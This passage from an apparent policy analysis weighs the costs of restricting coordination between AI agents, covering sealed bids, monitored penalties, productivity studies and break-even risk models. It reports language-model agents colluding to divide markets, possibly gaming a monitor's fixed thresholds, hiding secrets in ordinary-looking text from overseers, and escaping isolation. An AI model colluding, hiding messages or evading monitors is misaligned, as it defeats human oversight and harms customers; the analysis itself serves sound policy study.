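Readable messages are useful only if somebody reads them. A person who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would need about 1,170 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work, so in practice an AI would do most of the reading. Messages in plain language can also hide information. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research in which language models exchanged secrets inside ordinary-looking text without an overseer being able to tell.

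Requiring agents to communicate in words may sacrifice more efficiency as they improve, because text carries much less information than a language model's internal state can. The model works internally with long lists of numbers but outputs one token at a time. A token chosen from 100,000 options carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Most of that capacity might be useless to the receiver, but copies of one model could in principle exchange such lists directly and save the work of writing and reading text. No person could follow that exchange.

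Training can push in the same direction. Reinforcement learning that rewards agents only for finishing the task gives them no reason to keep their messages clear, and a penalty for using many tokens favours private shorthand. A developer can also reward clarity, but then the model learns to write what looks clear to the grader. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wen and others which found that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more persuasive.

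Reid and colleagues say one risk of multi-agent systems is that agents' messages gradually become impossible for humans to understand. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last.

No study appears to have measured how much requiring readable messages reduces agents' performance. A developer could measure this by training two groups of agents on the same tasks with the same computing power, requiring only one group to write readable messages, and comparing the results. The loss is probably small today, since agents already write to each other mostly in ordinary language. It would grow if somebody found a much better format.

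### One-shot exchange

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret offer and then learns the result. For agents, this means each sends one message and receives one answer, with no negotiation. Idowu and colleagues explain that competition authorities like the format because a cartel member can undercut the others and win the contract before they notice. In an open auction, the other members can see at once when one of them breaks the agreement, and can punish it.

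In the pricing game by Fish and colleagues, too, undercutting was a bad idea only because it risked a later price war, and that risk disappears if there is no later period.

Unfortunately, so does much useful cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports on CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark in which six language models played games that reward selfishness but leave everyone worse off if all are selfish. A score of 0 means nobody cooperated, and 1 means the players got the full benefit of cooperation.

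| What the agents could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Play once, with no other help | 0.07 |
| See a new partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| Play repeatedly with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Leave the decision to a mediator | 0.70 |
| Agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

In these games, agents barred from repeated dealings would lose about half of what cooperation can achieve (a drop in score from 0.59 to 0.07). A platform could recover that and more by enforcing contracts, but the agents would first have to propose and vote on a contract, which takes more contact than a sealed bid. Two sellers who want to keep prices high also face a cooperation problem, and Tewolde leaves open whether the same tools would help them solve it. The games are simple, and the scores apply to only one setup of each tool.

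Limiting agents to a one-shot exchange fails if the same agents meet again. If the same five agents bid every week and the auctioneer publishes the results, they can punish each other the next week for how they bid. Tewolde also found that models cooperated more when told the other player was similar to them, and it made little difference whether the similarity score was meaningful or random. An auctioneer who wants competition should therefore hide from each bidder which models the others use.

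Sealed bids suit standard goods, but a buyer who needs a custom-built machine has to ask questions and revise the order, and each round of questions weakens the protection that sealed bids provide.

### Logging with penalties

Agents that must interact repeatedly can be allowed to do so if someone records what they do and punishes collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this approach with only telling agents not to collude, in an experiment based on the market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*.

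Two firms sell the same two goods and decide each round how much of each to produce. In the original study, the price of a good is

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total amount that both firms produce. Suppose that each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and that their cheap goods differ. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap good and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm leaves one good to the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market is therefore worth about 356 a round to each firm, at the customers' expense.

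A penalty deters this if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the experiment, an ordinary program watched the quantities. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspended it from the market. Firms could earn their way back to good standing. Taking each round separately, the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough if the program catches at least 57% of cases. The middle fine of 1,350 is enough at 26%.

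The firms ran on three models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms in each pair used either the same model or different ones, and each condition had 90 runs.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitored penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

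The written ban made almost no difference to collusion on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This is good evidence that a sentence in the prompt will not stop agents from dividing a market when doing so is profitable. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The experiment is weaker evidence that penalties restore competition. The program monitored how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, and the researchers scored collusion with the same two measures. The agents also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring and how to recover from a penalty, so they may have learned to spread their production just enough to avoid a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. The prices customers paid would be a better test of whether competition returned.

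Profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall is fines and part is profit that the firms could earn only by colluding. The rule's real costs to the economy are running the monitor and punishing firms that did nothing wrong. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, but finding out how often it punishes innocent firms would require running it on agents known to compete.

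Enforcement is harder outside a laboratory. Idowu and colleagues note that it may be impossible to say which agent started a pattern that emerged from all of them. An owner can also replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record, and heavy penalties may deter agents from useful cooperation. Idowu and colleagues suggest borrowing leniency from cartel law, so that the first agent to report a scheme goes unpunished. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting the cartel.

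### Markets partly closed to the outside

A partly closed market lets agents trade freely with one another but controls what crosses into the outside economy. For example, a company could give 1,000 agents credits for buying computing time and data from each other, and let each convert at most $50 a day into real money. Together the agents could then pay out at most $50,000 a day, whatever went wrong inside the market. The cap does not stop them from colluding inside the market or from releasing information that could do harm outside it.

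According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) argues that safe economies of agents need incentives for good behaviour, identities that nobody can forge, records that nobody can alter and contracts that software can check. Agents still lack reliable identities, so an owner could get around the cap by running more agents.

The loss from a partial restriction depends on which trades it blocks. A $50 spending limit hardly affects an agent that buys printer paper, but it stops an agent from signing a $2,000 packaging contract without a person's approval. No experiment seems to have compared an open market of agents with a partly closed one, so any estimate of the benefit or the loss is a guess.

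### Comparison with full isolation

The losses in the table are in different units and come from different tests, so they can't be ranked. They do suggest that a rule that sounds milder than isolation can lower performance more. Strict labels reduced the score on one benchmark by 34 points, while keeping agents apart reduced scores by between 0 and 14 points in most of the tests that allow a comparison. One likely reason is that labels also restrict what a single agent may do with its own tools, which a ban on contact does not.

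| Rule | Harm it reduces | Measured cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | All harm that needs contact, but not shared errors or price matching | 0 to 14 points in most tests, nearly 40 in one | Moderate; mostly older models |
| Fixed message format | Planted instructions, leaks | None found | Weak; sound in theory |
| Labels on data | Planted instructions, leaks | 34 points with GPT-4o; finer rules probably cost less | Good for single agents, weak for groups |
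| Central checker | Spread of errors and attacks | About 20% more computing at OpenAI, for broader monitoring | Weak; depends on the system |
| Instructions to distrust messages | Spread of malicious instructions | 26 to 35 points fewer harmless requests followed; none measured for vaccines | Moderate; models from 2024 or earlier |
| Readable messages | Open agreements to collude | None found | Weak |
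| One-shot exchange | Collusion that relies on punishment | About half the gains from cooperation | Moderate; simple games only |
| Logging with penalties | Division of markets | 16% lower profit, much of it not a loss to the economy | Moderate; one experiment with two firms |
| Partly closed market | Financial losses outside the market | None found | Very weak; a proposal |

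## Which costs are hardest to estimate

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of several partial restrictions, or some much larger losses, such as trade that would never start under a ban. A few months of work would fill some of these gaps, but others would remain even after decades of data collection.

Four questions help to judge an estimate:

- Does anyone know what would have happened without the rule?
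- Has somebody with no stake in the answer measured the cost?
- Would the figure hold for newer models?
- Does a result from one laboratory or firm carry over to a whole economy?

The table applies these questions to seven costs and ranks them, by judgement, from the firmest estimate to the weakest. Engineering ranks first, although set tasks do better on two of the questions, because firms have already paid some of the engineering costs and an auditor could add them up.

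| Cost | Baseline without the rule | Independent measurement | Newer models | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computing | Partial | None; company figures only | Holds for storage and logins, less for testing | Partial; laboratories are unusual firms |
| Performance on set tasks | Good | Several studies | Doubtful | No |
| Output of firms | Partial | Good for AI tools in general, none for contact between agents | Unclear | Partial |
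| Delay to AI progress | Poor | One assessment of AI's help, none for contact | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Displacement | Poor | None | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Discoveries and markets that never appear | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defensive uses lost | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |

### Engineering bills and set tasks

OpenAI and Anthropic know roughly what they spent on securing their agents in 2026, but those totals also cover other security work. A few firms could show what isolation alone costs by recording the staff hours and computing used for it separately for six months and letting an auditor publish the result. The figure would stay accurate longer for separate storage than for sandbox tests, which will probably cost more as models improve.

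For set tasks, researchers can create a baseline by running the same task with and without contact between agents. Most results so far come from models that are now old. Repeating the test with every major new model, on equal token budgets, would keep the figures current. Even a perfect test would not show how much of a firm's work resembles the tasks.

### Lost activity is not lost output

Suppose a ban on contact between agents halved the amount of code a software firm wrote. The firm would probably lose less than half its output, because writing code is only an early stage of making a product.

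*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of tool raised activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
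|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With agents that work on their own added, the cumulative gain reached 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

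(0.75 · A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The two constants behind this formula come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times the old level. Applying the formula five times gives 1.54, 1.30, 1.19, 1.13 and finally 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10.

The next stage can't grow by more than 59%, however large A becomes. If agents that could communicate wrote ten times as much code as before, and a ban on communication reduced this to five times as much, the next stage would shrink by less than 1%.

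That calculation assumes that agents only write code. For agents working alongside developers, the model predicts far too little growth in the middle stages, probably because these agents also do some of the later work. An agent that reviews other agents' code relieves the human bottleneck, so banning such reviews could reduce output considerably while hardly changing how much code agents write.

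More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months, or in downloads of new products on Google's app store or its browser extension store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use and cover barely a year of coding agents.

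An estimate from before the agents of 2026 suggests the same. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, using a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. According to the summary of the paper's published data (2026), this raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

### What one company's mandate can show

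*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer within a year.

The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attributed a factor of 1.46 to AI use by comparing developers only with their coworkers in the same month. The rest of the rise affected everybody at once, so it could reflect the mandate, better models or something else. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that might be due to chance.

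A short experiment would miss the later changes that the study found. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew over the following months. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% before the mandate to 68% at the end, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

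If a strict ban treated automated review as contact between agents, people would have to review about 31% more pull requests to restore the earlier rate of 89%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Extra rounds of review could explain the delay, but studies disagree on whether AI-written code needs them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds, while He and colleagues found no increase.

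The study can't isolate the effect of the company's mandate, because the mandate started on the same day for everybody. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools. The company had told them it would count pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, although the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound for other firms, because this company put no limit on spending and had many new projects. In its older projects, the gain was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data don't show whether customers got more value.

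It is also unclear how the gain will change with newer models. In the company's data, the gain grew with each developer's accumulated use. Demirer et al. attribute most of the growth they observed to better models, because output among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but those developers were also gaining experience at the time. He et al. tried to separate the two causes, but an invented release date in August 2025 had as large an "effect" as the real ones. A ban would cost experienced firms the most if practice drives the gain, while the cost could jump with the next release if better models drive it.

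Neither study compares agents in contact with agents kept apart. Several firms could measure the difference by randomly assigning teams to one arrangement or the other for a year, with equal budgets, and comparing what customers use and pay for.

### Why laboratories cannot settle the question alone

Delay to AI progress is harder to estimate because a few companies hold the best data. Anthropic, one of these companies, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the laboratories.

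The internal figures mostly measure how much work AI does, but the speed of progress can depend on the work it doesn't do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a laboratory that has automated almost everything except one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. If agents finish 95% of a project's tasks almost instantly and people need 20 days for the other 5%, the project takes 20 days. Automating the last 5% would barely change the measured share but would reduce the project's duration to almost nothing. The paper also notes that many such measures record only automation that has already happened.

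Anthropic's index put the share of work that Claude leads at 26%. The company built the index from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint, so it may miss work that nobody wrote down.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The GitHub developers who worked alongside agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before, but their releases rose by only 20%. Training a model is different from releasing an app, but the GitHub result is a good reason not to assume that progress at Anthropic grew as much as the amount of code.

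METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cites earlier METR research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of staff. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI automates it fully.

Companies may also have reasons to distort the figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that opposes a specific restriction has an incentive to overstate it, because a large contribution from AI makes the restriction look more damaging.

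Outside checks would help with this. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could verify the 26%, though the index does not cover contact between agents.

An experiment could measure how much restricting coordination slows one kind of research. The Next Web describes an AI safety project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. Evaluators could repeat such a project many times on the same computing budget, with the forum open in some runs and closed in others. They would also need to log how researchers spend their time, to find out what share of a whole training project is similar work.

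### Losses that leave no record

Displacement to open models is hard to measure because much of it could happen on private computers. The open models may also be worse in some respects than the systems they replace. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 1999 study of regulatory costs, in which some pesticide rules led farmers to switch to compounds that were less persistent but more acutely toxic. If one country adopts a restriction before its neighbours, researchers could compare open-model downloads and rentals of computing power on both sides of the border before and after the change. Downloads would be only a rough guide to use, because a single copy can run one agent or a thousand.

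The value of markets that never form is even harder to estimate, because there are no transactions to measure. A small trial may also miss most of this value. Ten firms have 45 possible trading pairs and a thousand have 499,500, so agents that find unexpected partners may be of little use in a pilot but very useful in a large market. Governments could learn more by allowing contact between agents in some regions or industries several years before others, then comparing prices, new suppliers and new companies.

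The effect of restrictions on discoveries is hard to estimate because rare successes make the average unreliable. A research funder could run a trial that decides by lottery which teams may use groups of agents. If one project in a thousand leads to a breakthrough, a trial with 200 projects has about an 82% chance of containing none. The trial could still measure ordinary progress, such as the number of results that other teams reproduce.

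The cost of restricting defensive uses is the hardest to estimate because even the direction of the net effect is uncertain. When somebody repairs a software flaw in time, nobody can count the damage this prevents. Teams of agents found the Brotli flaw for OpenAI, so the benefit exists, but attackers could use similar teams. Organisers of a cybersecurity exercise could give both sides the same models on copies of real networks and vary which side's agents may communicate. They could then compare how long it takes to find and repair flaws to learn which side gains more from communication. Real attackers, however, can ignore the ban, and they will change their methods once they know the defenders' limits.

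### Forecasts of past regulation

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares governments' forecasts of the cost of rules with later estimates, mostly for American environmental and workplace safety rules. About half of the 28 forecasts of total cost were too high, and only three were too low.

Their 1999 version, which covers 25 rules, shows where the errors arose. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of the forecast or within the forecast's own margin of error.

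| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Unexpected inventions made some rules cheaper than forecast. When American officials first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the substitute HFC-134a commercially. A few years later it was in most new American car air conditioners. Spending under a 1976 rule for coke ovens was also far below the forecast, but mainly because many firms did not fully comply, so workers got less protection too. A ban on coordination between AI agents would likewise look cheap if firms quietly evaded it.

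Forecasts of regulatory costs can be right on average even when most are too high, which is a reason for caution before assuming that a forecast for a ban on coordination is probably too high (Simpson, 2011, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*). For example, if five rules are each forecast to cost 100, and four end up costing 60 and one 260, four of the forecasts were too high but the average cost was still 100. Simpson, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, tested 18 pairs of forecasts and later estimates and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average. The small sample makes this a weak test, but his main finding is that individual forecasts are often far off.

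Forecasts from the affected industry have a worse record. Simpson summarises a 1997 study by Hart Hodges in which all twelve initial estimates, mainly from industry, were too high, and eleven were more than double the actual cost. AI companies' estimates of what a restriction would cost them deserve similar suspicion, at least for engineering costs.

The record is little help in estimating several other costs. The forecasts usually covered equipment and running costs but left out discouraged investment and delayed innovation, so we can't tell from them whether people overestimate those losses. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole American economy in which the long-run cost of regulation exceeded direct spending by 30 to 50%. But those models describe established industries, whose products people were already buying, and much of the trade between agents does not exist yet.

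The sample also contains few bans. Regulators underestimated only two of the total costs in the sample, and one was the cost of banning the pesticide aldicarb. Banning another pesticide, dinoseb, saved money, but only after regulators let farmers use a different chemical, paraquat. The CFC phase-out cost less than first forecast because chemists found substitutes. Whether a ban on coordination would cost more than forecast, like the aldicarb ban, or less, like the CFC phase-out, depends on how well single agents, ordinary programs and people can replace groups of agents. Current tests suggest that these substitutes often work for short tasks but work much less well for some long ones.

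Timing further weakens the comparison. Industry had about two years to look for alternatives while officials prepared the CFC rule. A forecast for AI agents could be out of date before a law takes effect, because groups of agents and the substitutes for them keep improving. Harrington and colleagues also note that defence projects and private projects that are the first of their kind tend to run far over budget. Keeping thousands of capable agents apart is closer to such a project than to fitting a known filter to a chimney, so even the engineering forecast could be too low.

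Flexible rules are more likely to cost less than expected. In the 1999 sample, regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting firms choose how to comply, and notes that rules often include a way to relax them if compliance costs far more than expected. Legislators could add such a provision to a restriction on agents, for example by suspending the restriction for a particular use once audited costs pass a set limit. This would protect firms from unexpected engineering costs, but it would not protect society from losing discoveries that nobody knows the restriction prevented.

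## Weighing the costs against the risks

To judge a restriction, a legislator has to compare what it costs with the harm it prevents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does this by expressing both in money per year. So many of the costs and harms are still unmeasured that this method can't settle whether to restrict coordination between AI agents, but it can show which disagreements would change the answer.

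### The break-even probability

Let p be the yearly probability of a serious harm from coordination, H the size of that harm, and e the share of the risk that the rule removes. The rule then prevents an expected loss of e·p·H a year. Against this stand C, the yearly cost in engineering, lost output and delay, and R, the expected harm that the rule itself causes, for instance because one agent can no longer warn others about an error. The rule pays if

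e · p · H > C + R

Dividing by e·H gives the break-even probability, the yearly chance of harm above which the rule prevents more loss than it causes:

p* = (C + R) / (e · H)

All the figures in the table are invented.

| C + R per year | H | e | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 10% |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 50% |
| $50 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5 | 1% |
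| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 20% |

Doubling the cost, C + R, doubles the break-even probability, and so does halving e or H. But people can reasonably disagree about e and H by much larger factors than about the cost. Suppose their estimates of C + R run from $25 billion to $100 billion, those of e from 0.05 to 0.8, and those of H from $100 billion to $10 trillion. If we start from the top row and change one term at a time, the break-even probability ranges from 5% to 20% as the cost varies, from 6% to 100% as e varies, and from 1% to 100% as H varies. Yet companies and researchers have mostly measured parts of C.

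The term e is the product of three factors: the share of the risk that needs contact between agents, the share of that contact the rule actually stops, and the share of the stopped activity that doesn't move elsewhere. With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, e is about 0.34. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but the second factor turned out to be close to zero.

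If activity moves to another country and is just as dangerous there, the move lowers e. If the move makes it more dangerous, for example because nobody monitors it any more, the extra danger is counted in R.

The formula suits rare, separate disasters. For a harm that continues all year, such as pricing agents keeping prices high, p is 1 and H is the annual loss.

### Permanent harm and the value of waiting

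The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $100 billion. An economy can absorb the smaller loss and change its rules afterwards. If the larger loss is permanent, it also removes the chance to recover by changing the rules, and the formula leaves out the value of that chance.

An invented example shows how much the chance to learn about a danger first can be worth. Contact between agents brings $50 billion a year for ten years, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case allowing it causes $1 trillion of permanent damage. A year of research would reveal whether it is dangerous.

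| Choice | Calculation | Expected result over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Allow contact now | 10 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 | $300 billion |
| Wait a year, then allow it only if it is safe | 0.8 × 9 × 50 | $360 billion |
| Ban it for the whole ten years | – | $0 |

Here, a one-year ban passes the cost-benefit test but a ten-year ban does not. The one-year ban's advantage comes entirely from what people learn during the year. If people learned nothing from the research and contact went ahead anyway, waiting would yield only $250 billion.

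Critics of regulation reply that bans can be hard to reverse too. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, from Faster, Please!, argues that some laws, such as the American environmental review law of 1970, have stayed in force for decades after their drawbacks became obvious. In the calculation above, waiting is better than allowing contact at once only if the chance that the ban outlives a favourable result is below one in six. A single law picked by a critic doesn't show how high that chance usually is, and governments do sometimes withdraw restrictions. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An expiry date would lower the risk of a ban outliving a favourable result, because the ban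 would end unless legislators voted to keep it.

Another way to keep the choice open is to prepare a restriction without imposing it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the AI company employees who signed the July letter on pacing do not want a pause. He said the companies want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Developers could prepare to restrict coordination between agents by building and testing separated systems while agents still communicate. This would cost less than a ban and shorten the disruption if a ban became necessary.

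### A model in which slow adoption is best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the value to a whole economy of waiting to adopt a new technology. In its model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one has disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to the new technology's capability.

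An industry should switch once

αN − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the industry, and δ is the damage it would do there. The current probability that a disaster will ever happen is μ. If one is coming, it arrives at the yearly rate λ, and η is the chance that the industry then cannot switch back. The discount rate ρ makes later gains count for less. The left side is what the industry gains this year by switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. This repeats the break-even comparison every year with an updated probability.

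In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman started with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assumed that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half the industries using the new technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. They also assumed that the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years at the lower growth rate and nine years at the higher one.

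A technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. When growth is close to the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it, while the possible damage grows with the technology. Where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

The model assumes that society cares only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. The only reasons for caution in the model are that society can learn more over time and that some harm is irreversible. An expected-value calculation can therefore account for permanent harm, as long as it includes the option to wait.

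The long delays depend on the chosen numbers. If a disaster would take two years to arrive on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about 12 or 13 years. In the slower-growth case, if only a tenth of industries were unable to switch back, the first ones should switch after about six years instead of 18. Firms can influence that share. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells agents to stop and then checks that they have lost all access and have stopped acting. It says the drill should cover agents working as a team.

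Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. This assumption fits a ban on contact between agents badly, because most of what researchers know about sabotage and price-fixing between agents comes from putting agents in contact. Under a total ban, ten years without incident would be little evidence that contact is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use may speed up learning and that this could justify experiments in a few industries. The model also leaves out rules on how people use the technology, and they note that faster adoption can be best if such rules prevent misuse.

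### Growth against the risk of extinction

Human extinction has no obvious price, so H is hard to fill in for the worst case. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derived one from what people pay to reduce everyday dangers. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 by this measure, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, running advanced AI for another year raises consumption by g and brings extinction with probability δ. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

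v · δ ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, now about 6. As people get richer, v rises, and at some point it is best to stop.

Jones set g at 10% and tried two values for the yearly risk, which he calls "completely made up". With a 2% risk, society should stop at once, because 6 × 2% is more than 10%. With a 1% risk, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, but if it is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being.

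| Risk aversion | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In a second version of the model, the risk is one-off and AI can also lengthen lives. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer, but 29% if it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Longer lives offset the risk directly because both are measured in years of life, while extra consumption quickly loses its value. Medicines delayed by a restriction on agents could therefore matter much more than lost profits.

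The simple rule also works for a small part of AI. Suppose a ban on contact between agents permanently lowered consumption by 0.3%, a figure invented for illustration. The ban would be worthwhile if it removed more than 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk, which is 0.3% divided by 6. If e is 0.5, coordination would have to carry an extinction risk of more than one in a thousand to justify the ban. Risk aversion makes almost no difference to this result, because it determines how v changes as people become much richer, and a 0.3% change in consumption is too small to matter.

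When H is this large, R needs the same treatment. A ban might add its own chance of catastrophe, r, by driving users to open models that nobody monitors. It then pays if

(e · p − r) · H > C

When H is enormous, the cost C hardly affects the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether e·p is larger than r. Suppose p is 0.1% and e is 0.5, so the ban removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. If displacement adds 0.06 percentage points, the ban makes things worse even if it costs nothing. To justify a ban, people who fear extinction therefore have to show that it would lower the total risk, as well as that the stakes are high.

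Jones left out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI until the risk is lower. He took up spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), which starts from what the United States effectively "spent" during the Covid-19 pandemic. A post for readers in the effective altruism movement, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends his earlier model to pauses. According to a correction of August 2025, the original program had settled on answers that were only the best among nearby ones, and in the repaired version a pause is the best choice in some cases. Small changes to a model of this kind can reverse which policy comes out best. No economist seems to have modelled contact between agents separately from AI as a whole.

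### The case for strict isolation

The October 2026 open letter from scientists comes closest to this position, though only for cyber-capable models. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *An Economy of AI Agents*, signed the letter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). A person can expect large gains from trade between agents and still want the most dangerous models disconnected.

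Their best argument is that milder rules require somebody to foresee which messages, tools and permissions are dangerous, and capable models keep finding combinations that nobody foresaw. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that capabilities will by default advance faster than security, and that robust containment will probably take years to develop. Physical disconnection requires much less foresight than a filter. If a failure could be permanent, waiting behind an air gap until better methods exist resembles the one-year wait in the example above.

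The supporters' position depends on isolation working and on nobody who isn't covered by the rule building the same systems without isolation. The Center for AI Safety's forecast supports caution but makes the first condition less likely to hold. If robust containment is years away, isolation will work poorly at the start, when supporters most want the rule. This objection applies more to software barriers than to a machine with no outside connection.

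### The case for partial restriction

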